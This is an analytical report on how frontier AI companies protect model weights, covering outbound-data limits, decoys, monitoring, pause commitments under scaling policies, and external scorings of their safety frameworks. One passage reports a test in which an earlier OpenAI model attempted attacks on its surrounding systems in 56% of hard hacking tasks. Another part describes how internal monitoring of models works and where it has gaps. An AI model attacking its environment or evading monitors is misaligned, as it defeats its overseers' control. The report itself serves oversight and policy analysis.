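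In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits on outbound data "preliminary" and did not say what they were. It expected to lower them until it would be very difficult to steal the model weights before someone noticed, and said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

### Noticing a thief in time

Slowing down a thief helps only if someone is watching for the theft. Anthropic planned to collect its main security logs in one place, search them automatically and check by hand who had accessed the weights. It also planned to set up decoys, including fake model weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so an alert from one is much less likely to be a false alarm than an alert about unusual traffic.

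Decoys place almost no burden on researchers. Logging reduces their privacy somewhat, and close monitoring of AI models also uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models during training and testing adds about 20% to the computing power used to run them in that work. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes.

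If a company stopped a theft of model weights after an hour, a thief copying at 100 megabits a second would have about 45 gigabytes, just over 2% of the files in the example. If the company took a week, the thief would have all of them.

### Protecting buildings

Limits on network traffic do not stop a thief who carries a drive out of the building. Anthropic planned to search its premises for intruders and listening devices and to have testers attempt break-ins. It later listed layered office security, rules for guests and secure destruction of old storage media. These measures make it harder for researchers to invite visitors, and stricter versions would prevent researchers from doing some work at home.

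Physical security has to cover data centres as well as offices, since the weights are stored in data centres. OpenAI's *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, also from 2024, listed physical security at data centres as one of six areas that still needed research and investment.

### Testing the controls

Both companies pay people to attack their systems. Anthropic uses outside specialists and rewards people who report weaknesses. OpenAI has used internal and external attack teams and a security consultancy, according to Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training*. By August 2026 it was also investing in continuous simulated attacks run by its own models. The tests take up engineers' time, especially when something needs fixing. Anthropic said that outside audits of its first ASL-3 design led to important suggestions for improving it.

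A published list of security controls shows that a company has thought about them. Anyone assessing whether the controls work has to see what happens when someone tries to get past them.

| Control | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted hardware | A list of approved suppliers | Experts take apart randomly chosen devices and find no tampering |
| Approved software only | A written policy | A harmless but unapproved program fails to run on randomly chosen computers |
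| Compartments | A chart of who may see what | Testers with an ordinary researcher's account cannot reach the weights |
| Approval by several people | A description of the procedure | Approvers turn down a test request that has no good reason |
| Outgoing-data limits | A stated limit | Testers try to send out a huge dummy file by every route, and staff stop them early |
| Logs and decoys | Confirmation that they exist | Staff notice a staged theft long before it could finish |
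| Physical security | Guards and cameras | A hired team fails to carry out a marked drive |

Passing these tests once is not enough, because exceptions to controls tend to accumulate. Anthropic's May 2025 report listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do. A judge should therefore ask how many exceptions there are, who approved them and when they expire.

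A control can also work well where it is applied but be missing elsewhere. The same report described filters against help with biological weapons as central to Anthropic's deployment safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms Anthropic used to collect human feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The filters were deployment safeguards rather than security controls, but a limit on outgoing data could have the same kind of gap, and readers could not tell from a published list of controls.

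Monitoring has also had gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report, noted that one form of monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had extended this monitoring to "most" other internal use of frontier models as agents.

OpenAI had a similar experience. It described blocking outgoing traffic by default, but two years later the Hugging Face attack led it to pause research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then added controls so that compromising one system would not be enough to let an attacker out.

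Certificates and staffing figures are weaker evidence than attack tests. Anthropic holds several general security certificates, including ISO 27001, but these don't show that it could stop an organised criminal gang from stealing a model. It also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security, just inside the 5–10% it had expected to need. That figure included "security-adjacent roles", and the share without them might have been below 5%.

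### Progress on Anthropic's security goals

Anthropic's plans for security beyond ASL-3 are goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic (2026) last updated on 19 October.

| Goal | Target date | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a small prototype of research under extreme security, and list the components and costs | 15 May 2026, later moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", but without matching physical security |
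| Build a prototype that checks which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Record all critical AI development work centrally and have AI search the records for threats ("eyes on everything") | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Complete a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements ("leveling up across the board") | 1 July 2027 | Not yet due; Anthropic has added goals for data centre buildings and computing platforms |

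The first prototype was meant to measure how much extreme security would slow researchers down. Anthropic ran real types of work in it, but its update gives no figure. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company postponed the project in May to put more effort into the long list of improvements. The company then doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", so the prototype may have made it more optimistic.

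The second prototype deals with tampering. If an attacker secretly replaced or altered a model, its outputs would no longer match the approved weights. While building the prototype, Anthropic began attaching digital signatures to all the text its models produce internally, and this caught one rare, harmless fault. This is modest evidence that the check works, because nobody had planted the fault.

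The remaining goals are harder to judge. Anthropic can complete a "strong majority" of the improvements while leaving out the most difficult ones. It also removes some details from the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees can read the complete version, so they can judge better than outsiders whether the company met its goals.

The timing is a more serious problem. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. States would badly want to steal such a model, but the deadline for the broadest set of security improvements is not until July. The company says it hopes to meet its goals on time or early.

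### The dispute over cloud providers' staff

Many copies of Anthropic's model weights are stored in other companies' data centres. In November 2025, Claude was running in many Amazon and Google data centres, and Microsoft had just agreed to host it too. That month, Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that this put the company in breach of the policy then in force, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in which Anthropic promised strong protection against "corporate espionage teams".

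Habryka reasoned that if a senior executive at one of those companies ordered a theft, the company's staff would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and a competent team could extract the weights while the model was running. Habryka guessed there was about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk in the next year. But the policy promised protection against a class of attacker, whether or not those attackers were likely to try.

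Anthropic's deputy head of information security, Jason Clinton, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said that the policy did not cover the attack Habryka described, because a May 2025 revision had excluded sophisticated insiders. Both statements can be true, since Anthropic can require those protections at a cloud site without promising that they would stop the people who run it.

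Habryka objected that few readers would take "insiders" to include another company's executives. Karnofsky thought the broader meaning was natural and cited a US government definition that seemed to support it. But he later explained that he had been thinking of people with *authorised* access to the weights. He did not know why the policy referred instead to access to systems that process the weights. Habryka replied that most data centre managers are not authorised to access the weights, so on Karnofsky's reading ASL-3 would have to stop them after all.

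Another participant argued that the attack would fail anyway. Amazon designed its Nitro computing system so that its own staff could not access customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine that claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it. He added that Anthropic had itself published a paper on the protections needed against such attacks, and that most of those protections were not yet standard in data centres.

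The Nitro design protects well against a cloud employee misusing an account, but it is less convincing against a skilled team that can open the machine. Anthropic could learn more by hiring such a team to try to extract a dummy model at a cloud site than by debating the definition of "insider".

The wording still matters because a criminal gang might bribe a data centre technician, which seems more likely than a theft ordered by a cloud company's executives. Anthropic's May 2025 report requires hosts to have protections against insiders, but if the technician counts as a sophisticated insider, ASL-3 does not guarantee that those protections will work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still relies on the ASL-3 protections, so it has the same ambiguity.

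OpenAI faces a similar problem when other countries host its models. In a 2025 document on such projects, it promised that nobody would get access without its direct approval. A thief inside the building would ignore that rule, so the promise depends on the hardware and on whoever guards it. Anthropic is now building its own data centres, where it will no longer have to rely on another company's guards but will have to vet and monitor the people who can touch the machines.

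## What companies do when the required security is not ready

Tests can reveal a dangerous ability within days, while some security measures take years to build. A company whose model reaches a threshold before the required security is ready can stop training, delay or restrict the release, proceed while acknowledging the risk, or change the policy so that it no longer requires the missing protection.

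### What each framework allows

| Choice | Anthropic until February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training | Must stop if it lacks adequate safeguards, with an exception for careless competitors | Must delay in two cases, both about models that cross the automated-research threshold; otherwise may choose to | Must halt at "Critical" until it has specified adequate safeguards |
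| Delay or restrict release | Same as for training | Same as for training | Must hold back a "High" or "Critical" model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Go ahead and admit the risk | Only under the exception | May do so, but has to explain in a Risk Report why the benefits justify it | May lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
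| Change the policy | May do so | May do so with board approval | May do so, and is now rewriting the framework |

Google DeepMind words the security levels in its framework as recommendations, so going ahead without meeting them would not clearly break a promise.

All three companies also signed the Seoul commitments of 2024. The promise to stop in those commitments has no exception for competition, but a company could define its thresholds by how much risk it adds to the risk others already pose.

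Changing the policy is the easiest choice for a company and the hardest for outsiders to object to in time. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it could drop a requirement on the day it would otherwise have failed to meet it. The company says it will try not to weaken the goals in its safety roadmap just because it cannot reach them, but that promise does not cover the policy itself. Anyone checking a company should compare the date of each policy change with the dates of its model tests.

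### Anthropic's pledge to pause

From 2023, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. The policy always had an exception, though many people took it as a promise to pause whatever competitors did. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI researchers Williams and Freund trace how the exception grew. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act.

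Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0 of its policy, published in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the biggest change was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. The policy now has one list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security that could stop state hackers is on the second list, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit" to following that list unilaterally.

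Anthropic's old and new policies both depend on what competitors do, but their defaults differ. The old policy started from strong protections and allowed weaker ones if competitors were careless. The new one starts from weaker protections and promises more only if competitors are careful or far behind. The difference matters most when nobody knows how well competitors protect their models, because the old policy then required strong protections and the new one does not. This is the usual situation, since companies keep the details of their security secret.

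Anthropic also dropped a promise about AI that automates research. Under its old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic now only recommends that the industry make a "strong argument" of this kind, and for a more capable class of model.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds were ambiguous, and even a long laboratory trial on biological risks had not resolved the ambiguity, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, the company thought it might be impossible to achieve the protections for later thresholds alone. It could have defined those protections loosely enough to make them easy, but said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

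Williams and Freund report another reason for removing the pledge to pause, which is that it gives companies an incentive not to admit they have crossed a threshold. Removing the pledge weakens that incentive, though a finding that a model is dangerous can still harm sales.

Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. It promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections, but Williams and Freund think it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not keep them. In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in situations the policy does not list, and in version 3.4 it says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Nobody could show that Anthropic had broken this promise, because it could consider a pause and then decide against one. Version 3.4 is still the latest listed on Anthropic's policy page, which was last updated on 2 December 2026.

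### The three cases that depend on competitors

An appendix to version 3.4 describes what Anthropic will do in three situations, two of which involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automated AI research.

1. **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will. It then requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has one, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
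2. **Competitors are careful.** Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will then match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.
3. **A competitor has a better safeguard.** The safeguard significantly reduces one of the main risks, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

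The table applies these rules to some possible situations.

| Situation | Has Anthropic promised to delay? |
|---|---|
| Its model can automate AI research, and competitors are clearly a year behind | Yes |
| Two competitors have similar models, and both clearly have strong protections | Yes, if its own are weaker |
| Two competitors have similar models, and one is careless | No |
| Two competitors have similar models, and nobody knows how well they protect them | No |
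| Its model can help design a novel biological weapon but cannot automate research | No |

A single careless competitor therefore releases Anthropic from the second promise, even if all the others are careful. The first promise depends on Anthropic's lead, which shrinks while the company pauses. Suppose Anthropic leads by four months and needs nine to build the missing security. If competitors keep working at the same pace, they will catch up after about four months, and Anthropic may then resume with the security less than half finished.

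The most surprising gap involves biological weapons. Anthropic recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 for models that pose this risk, but it has not promised to delay such a model until that security exists, even if the company is far ahead of everyone else.

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a case applies and will have to use its judgement. Its two promises to delay require clear or strong evidence about competitors, so uncertainty will usually favour carrying on over delaying.

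### When marginal risk carries the argument

Outside those cases, Anthropic may go ahead with a dangerous model on the grounds that competitors' models already pose much of the same danger. The policy places two conditions on this marginal-risk argument.

Anthropic must add to its Risk Report if it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. The report must then cover how competitors' abilities and safeguards compare with Anthropic's, how the comparison affected the decision, the benefits of continuing, and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal risk argument plays a "major role", the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

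The extra approval is a real check, but someone has to judge whether the role was major. The Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of interpreting the policy, so one of the two people whose power the rule limits may make that judgment. The board and the trust could still object afterward, since they receive every Risk Report soon after its approval.

A deeper problem with arguments from marginal risk is that withdrawing any one model may barely reduce the risk, even when the models together add a lot. Suppose the chance of a biological attack is 1% a year when no capable model is available. The first company to release one raises the chance to 5%, and each later company adds only 0.1 percentage points because most attackers already have the help they need. With five companies, the chance is 5.4%. Each company can truthfully report that withdrawing its own model would lower the chance only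 to 5.3%, but if all five withdrew, it would fall to 1%.

So each company can be right that its own model adds little risk, while together the companies cause most of the danger. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. In the example, it would have to disclose the 5.4% as well as the 0.1. A board asked to approve such an argument should also ask whether competitors would hold back if the company did, because the calculation assumes they would not.

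### OpenAI's promise to halt

OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a blunter promise. If a model reaches any of its "Critical" thresholds, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The promise has no exception for when competitors are close, but OpenAI sets the standard it must meet before resuming.

The company's Astra model put this to the test in August 2026:

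- **7 August.** Unable to rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack, OpenAI paused the work on the model that did not yet meet its new, stricter security controls.
- **18 August.** OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Much of the work on Astra remained paused, but some training and testing continued under the new controls.
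- **28 August.** OpenAI restarted the large run.
- **1 September.** OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were now good enough for release.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as something the framework required. The framework uses the word "halt", but OpenAI never halted all work on Astra. OpenAI could argue that the new controls were the Critical standard, so work that met them could continue, or that the promise did not apply until it confirmed the finding on 1 September. Both arguments are plausible, but OpenAI had not published a standard under the name "Critical" beforehand, so outsiders could not check whether the controls were strong enough or had been set at a level the company could reach.

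The delay still had some benefit. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed these tests itself, and they measure how the model behaves, not how hard its weights are to steal. OpenAI also initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

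OpenAI's framework has a different clause about competitors. Fortune (2025) quoted the company as saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Decoder noted the condition that overall risk must not increase. Taken literally, this is strict, since weaker safeguards on a dangerous model nearly always add some risk. But if OpenAI counts only meaningful increases over the risk the rival has already caused, it can use the same marginal-risk argument as Anthropic. The clause does at least require a release, which the public can see, whereas Anthropic's old exception could apply when a competitor was merely about to reach a threshold. OpenAI did not invoke its clause in any of the three announcements about Astra.

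Since OpenAI is rewriting the framework, anyone who relies on the promise to halt should check whether the new version keeps it.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Anthropic delayed training its next model even though it had dropped its pledge nine months earlier. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that the delay would last at least six weeks so that the company could improve alignment and better protect the weights. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

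Press accounts conflated the training delay with two other decisions. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that catch misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of another model while it strengthened monitoring. Only the training delay has the six-week minimum, and only that delay was attributed to the security of the weights.

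Amodei said the training delay was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He did not attribute it to an incident, and the reports did not link it to a capability threshold or to any of the three competitor cases. Anthropic was using the freedom it had kept to pause when it chose, so it can also decide when to resume.

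Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. The difference is a rough measure of how much longer he will wait if competitors have to wait too.

### Does the collective-action argument hold?

Anthropic's case against a promise to pause rests on four claims:

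- The total risk depends on what all developers do.
- If one developer pauses, others will carry on with weaker protections.
- The developer that paused will fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
- The least careful developers will then set the pace, which makes the world less safe than if the careful one had continued.

Although the total risk depends on every company, some of it comes from one company alone. For example, another company's restraint does not protect a laboratory from sabotage by its own model. The argument is weakest when the missing safeguard is security, because a careful company that trains the world's best model without adequate security may have it stolen by the careless developer it was trying to stay ahead of.

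There is little evidence about whether competitors would carry on if one company paused. In February and July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". OpenAI's slowdown and Anthropic's delay were too short to show whether a competitor would use a long pause to overtake the company that paused.

The longer a company pauses, the further it falls behind. Anthropic evidently thinks it can tolerate a six-week pause, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, although one morning's trading is weak evidence of the long-term effect. Waiting years for security that could stop state hackers would be far more damaging.

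A company that loses the lead may also keep more influence than the argument assumes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic improves the industry through a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its good practices to attract staff and customers. He concedes in a footnote that this works to some extent even for a company that is not in the lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses this concession to argue that a company could set an example from second place without speeding up the race. He also considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate", which would make its lead less valuable.

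The final claim compares the danger of a careful company's unprotected model with the danger of a careless company taking the lead, and nobody has measured either. The greater danger may not be the same at every threshold, which is a reason to decide case by case. But the company making the decision profits from continuing, which is why people wanted a promise.

Critics object that a promise that lapses under competition fails in a close race, when it is most needed, since a company far ahead can wait with little risk of losing its lead. Williams and Freund share some of this concern and think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning that could have moved governments to act, whereas a report admitting high risk would get less attention.

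They nevertheless came to view the rewrite more favourably. In their view, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the pledge and used the exception, or dropped the pledge and explained why. They prefer the last, partly because a company that relies on an exception has an incentive to understate the risk it adds. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

Honesty is a good reason for Anthropic to drop a promise it would not keep, but it could have replaced that promise with a smaller one. For example, it could promise that if a model crosses a capability threshold before the required security is ready, it will delay the model by up to eight weeks, whatever competitors do. The November delay suggests it could keep such a promise. Williams and Freund propose other modest additions, such as minimum staffing for safety goals and board approval before releasing models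 above a certain level.

The other main objection is that every company can cite the others' weak security to justify its own. If two companies with weak security each promise to strengthen it only if the other does, both can keep their word while neither improves. Williams and Freund fear something worse, that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will copy its weaker commitments without its new reports. The promise to match a competitor's better safeguards encourages stronger security, but it takes effect only after a competitor improves, and it does not oblige Anthropic to wait.

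A law that bound every developer would remove the problem. Williams and Freund argued that, by its own logic, Anthropic should campaign harder for one. In November, Amodei called for rules that could block the training or deployment of models past certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". If Congress passed such a rule, American companies could no longer use one another as an excuse, but they could still cite Chinese competitors.

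### What would show that a competitor meets the condition?

Until such a law exists, these clauses are only as reliable as the evidence about competitors, so a company should have to provide more than its own impression of its competitors.

| Claim | Good evidence | Poor evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a similar model | Evaluators inside each leading company report what its unreleased models can do | Test scores of released models, since companies may have stronger ones in private |
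| All competitors with similar models protect them well | Outside testers try to steal a dummy model from each company and report how far they got | The competitors' published frameworks |
| A competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | The same testers run the same capability tests and attacks on both companies' products | The lack of a published framework |
| Going ahead adds little risk | Attackers could get the same help with the same task from a model already available to them | Similar scores on general tests of ability |

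The claim about a release is the easiest to verify, because anyone with an account can test the product. Claims about how secure model weights are are the hardest to verify. Competitors have good reason to hide their defences from one another, so an evaluator who works inside several companies could more easily confirm that all of them meet a standard without revealing how.

A company that cites a competitor's conduct to excuse not having the required security should name the competitor and the model, specify the dangerous ability and the missing safeguard, and publish the test results that support the comparison. It should also set a date for repeating the tests, because the excuse no longer applies if the competitor fixes the fault.

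## Scoring companies from what they publish

Outsiders cannot inspect a company's defences, so they score what it publishes. The two most detailed studies measure different things, so a company can do well in one and badly in the other without either being wrong. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on whether they had shown that they kept the eight White House commitments. Stelling and colleagues, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the quality of twelve companies' safety frameworks, whether or not the companies follow them.

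### How the White House commitments became 30 questions

The commitments are worded too generally to score directly, so Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a phrase in the text. The commitment on securing model weights became three indicators, and the one on public reporting became seven. A company got one point for each indicator if its own published documents showed that it had done what the phrase describes. The indicators count equally, so the overall score is the share of the 30 points that the company earned.

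The authors counted only what they had found by 31 December 2024. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. They read blog posts, technical reports and policies, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI or Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic.

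Two of the authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 of them, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The authors call this substantial agreement, but two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time, so 76% is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The authors attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording. They published a reason for every final score, so readers can check them.

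OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the other companies had signed at least 15 months before it.

The average was just over half, but the exact figure varies within the paper. The abstracts of the full paper and of the conference version, which Wang and colleagues published in October 2025, both give 52%. The company totals in the full paper's table of indicators average about 53%. Another table gives 49% because it counts each of the eight commitments equally, however many indicators it has. The text also gives Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI 83% each, but the indicator table gives Anthropic 80% and Microsoft 73%. These differences don't change the overall result, but the indicator table is the better source for a company's score.

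### One score worked through

OpenAI's total comes from these points:

| Commitment | Points available | OpenAI's points | What OpenAI had not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 3 | |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 4 | |
| Weight security | 3 | 2 | A programme for detecting insider threats |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 2 | 2 | |
| Watermarking | 4 | 4 | |
| Public reporting | 7 | 5 | The model's limitations; its appropriate uses |
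| Research on risks to society | 4 | 3 | Giving its trust and safety team real power |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | Helping citizens understand AI |
| **Total** | **30** | **25** | |

OpenAI scored 25 out of 30 points, or 83%. If it had scored zero on weight security, it would have had 23 points, or 77%, and would still have been among the top companies.

A zero on weight security lowers a company's overall score by at most 10 percentage points. A company that published nothing about protecting its weights but met every other indicator would score 90%, higher than any company in the study. Meta scored zero on weight security and 67% overall. If each commitment counted equally, a zero would lower the score by up to 12.5 points, which is still not much for the only commitment that deals with theft of the model.

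Palantir's total differs by 10 percentage points between two parts of the paper, on the same evidence, because the authors treat a promise that hardly applies to the company in two different ways. They did not think Palantir developed frontier models, and in the detailed tables they gave it all three points for weight security by default, for a total of 47%. In the main text, they list it among the companies with a zero for weight security and give its total as 37%.

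Similarly, they gave all four watermarking points to companies whose flagship models produce no audio or images, which helped make watermarking the highest-scoring commitment, at 92%. Anthropic earned four points this way, compared with two for protecting its weights.

The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group through which AI developers share safety information, averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 39%. Members got credit on two indicators for this sharing, but that credit explains at most 7 percentage points of the gap.

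### What the companies had shown about weight security

The average for weight security was 17%, the lowest of the eight commitments, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (With Palantir's three default points, the average would be 23% and ten companies would have zero.) The five companies that scored anything earned eight points between them out of a possible 48:

| Indicator | Companies that met it |
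|---|---|
| Security controls specifically for model weights | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Programme for detecting insider threats to models or AI services | Anthropic |
| Access to weights limited to staff who need it | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

Companies got no credit for general cloud security or for limits on access to code or data. Nvidia and Salesforce both help customers detect insider threats, but this did not count because neither had clearly said that it used such detection on its own AI work. Meta had said only that it intended to set up a programme.

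Anthropic lost the point for limiting access because its policy described tools for managing access without saying that they restricted access to weights. Five months after the cut-off, it published the report that describes physical security keys, approval by a colleague and access that expires. It would probably get the point today, but people outside the company couldn't tell from the change in score how much its security had improved and how much it was just describing it more fully.

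Some of the zeros are weak evidence about the risk of theft. Meta's was based on Llama 3.3, whose weights Meta had published, although the commitment covers only unreleased weights. Nobody needed to steal Llama 3.3, but Meta's protection of its unpublished models still mattered.

The scores can also be too generous. The authors gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some abuse.

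### Scoring the frameworks themselves

Stelling and colleagues asked what a company's framework commits it to, and used the practice of older high-risk industries as the yardstick. They used 65 criteria in four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- identifying risks
- deciding how much risk is acceptable and setting thresholds
- reducing risk through security, deployment safeguards and monitoring
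- governance, including who decides and who audits

Each criterion gets a score from 0% to 100%, and the criteria within a group have different weights. A firm "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". One researcher drafted the scores for three of the groups, another drafted those for governance, and two more reviewed them all. The researchers also published their reasons and suggestions for improvement.

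The scores are much lower than those for the White House commitments, mainly because the standard, which the paper calls "aspirational", is much higher. The median company got 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would get 54%, three times the median, though nobody knows whether every practice would work equally well at another company.

The table gives the overall results and the scores for two groups of security criteria. "Security thresholds" measures how clearly a framework specifies the level of protection each dangerous ability requires. "Security measures" covers how precisely it describes the controls and how well it shows they are enough. The last column gives the weight-security scores from Wang and colleagues for the companies that appear in both studies.

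| Company | Framework overall | Security thresholds | Security measures | White House commitment on weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 30% | 40% | 67% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 5% | 40% | 67% |
| G42 | 24% | 45% | 34% | Did not sign |
| Meta | 21% | 38% | 10% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 63% | 25% | 33% (Google) |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 49% | 67% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 74% | 33% |
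| xAI | 16% | 13% | 0% | Did not sign |
| Nvidia | 16% | 13% | 30% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% | 6% | Did not sign |
| Naver | 10% | 5% | 0% | Did not sign |
| Cohere | 8% | 13% | 19% | 0% |

Google DeepMind scored highest on security thresholds because it matched dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels and gave reasons for each match. G42 had the highest qualitative subscore but gave no measurable level. OpenAI scored almost nothing because it did not say what would count as enough protection.

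Amazon scored highest on security measures. Its framework describes them over nearly three pages and names the encryption standards the company uses. Amazon also uses mathematical methods to verify some of its controls. xAI scored zero because it said only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

A useful security commitment needs both a stated level of protection and measures that could achieve it. No company reached 35% on both. Amazon described good security measures but didn't clearly say which attackers they had to stop, while Google DeepMind named the attackers but said much less about its measures.

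These findings barely affect the overall scores, because security thresholds make up 1.7% of the total and security measures 4.4%. A score of 100% on security thresholds would have raised OpenAI's total by less than two points, and zeros on both would have lowered Amazon's from 18% to about 14%. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a company commits to protecting its model weights.

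SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, then ranked that framework third of twelve. The authors disclose this and publish their reasons, so readers can check the scores, but a scorer who had not been involved would have been better placed to judge G42.

The results are also out of date for several companies. Anthropic ranks first, but its score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. The study gave that version 50% for its promise to pause when safeguards are not ready, a promise Anthropic has since dropped.

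Keeping the same criteria over time does help reveal when a company weakens its framework. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, the company said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications, and its scores fell. The authors note that xAI might have weakened only the document, not its practice. Readers could not tell whether it had, because xAI published no explanation.

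### The ratings of 2026

The broadest current rating of companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies, as Krishan (2026) reported in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. The experts considered 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing, and gave grades on the American scale from A+ to F. These grades therefore depend more on the experts' judgement than a count of yes-or-no answers would.

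Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, with Mistral last. The best grade for safety frameworks was a B-. On "existential safety", or preparation for the most extreme dangers, no company did better than a D+ and six of the nine got an F, according to the Future of Life Institute.

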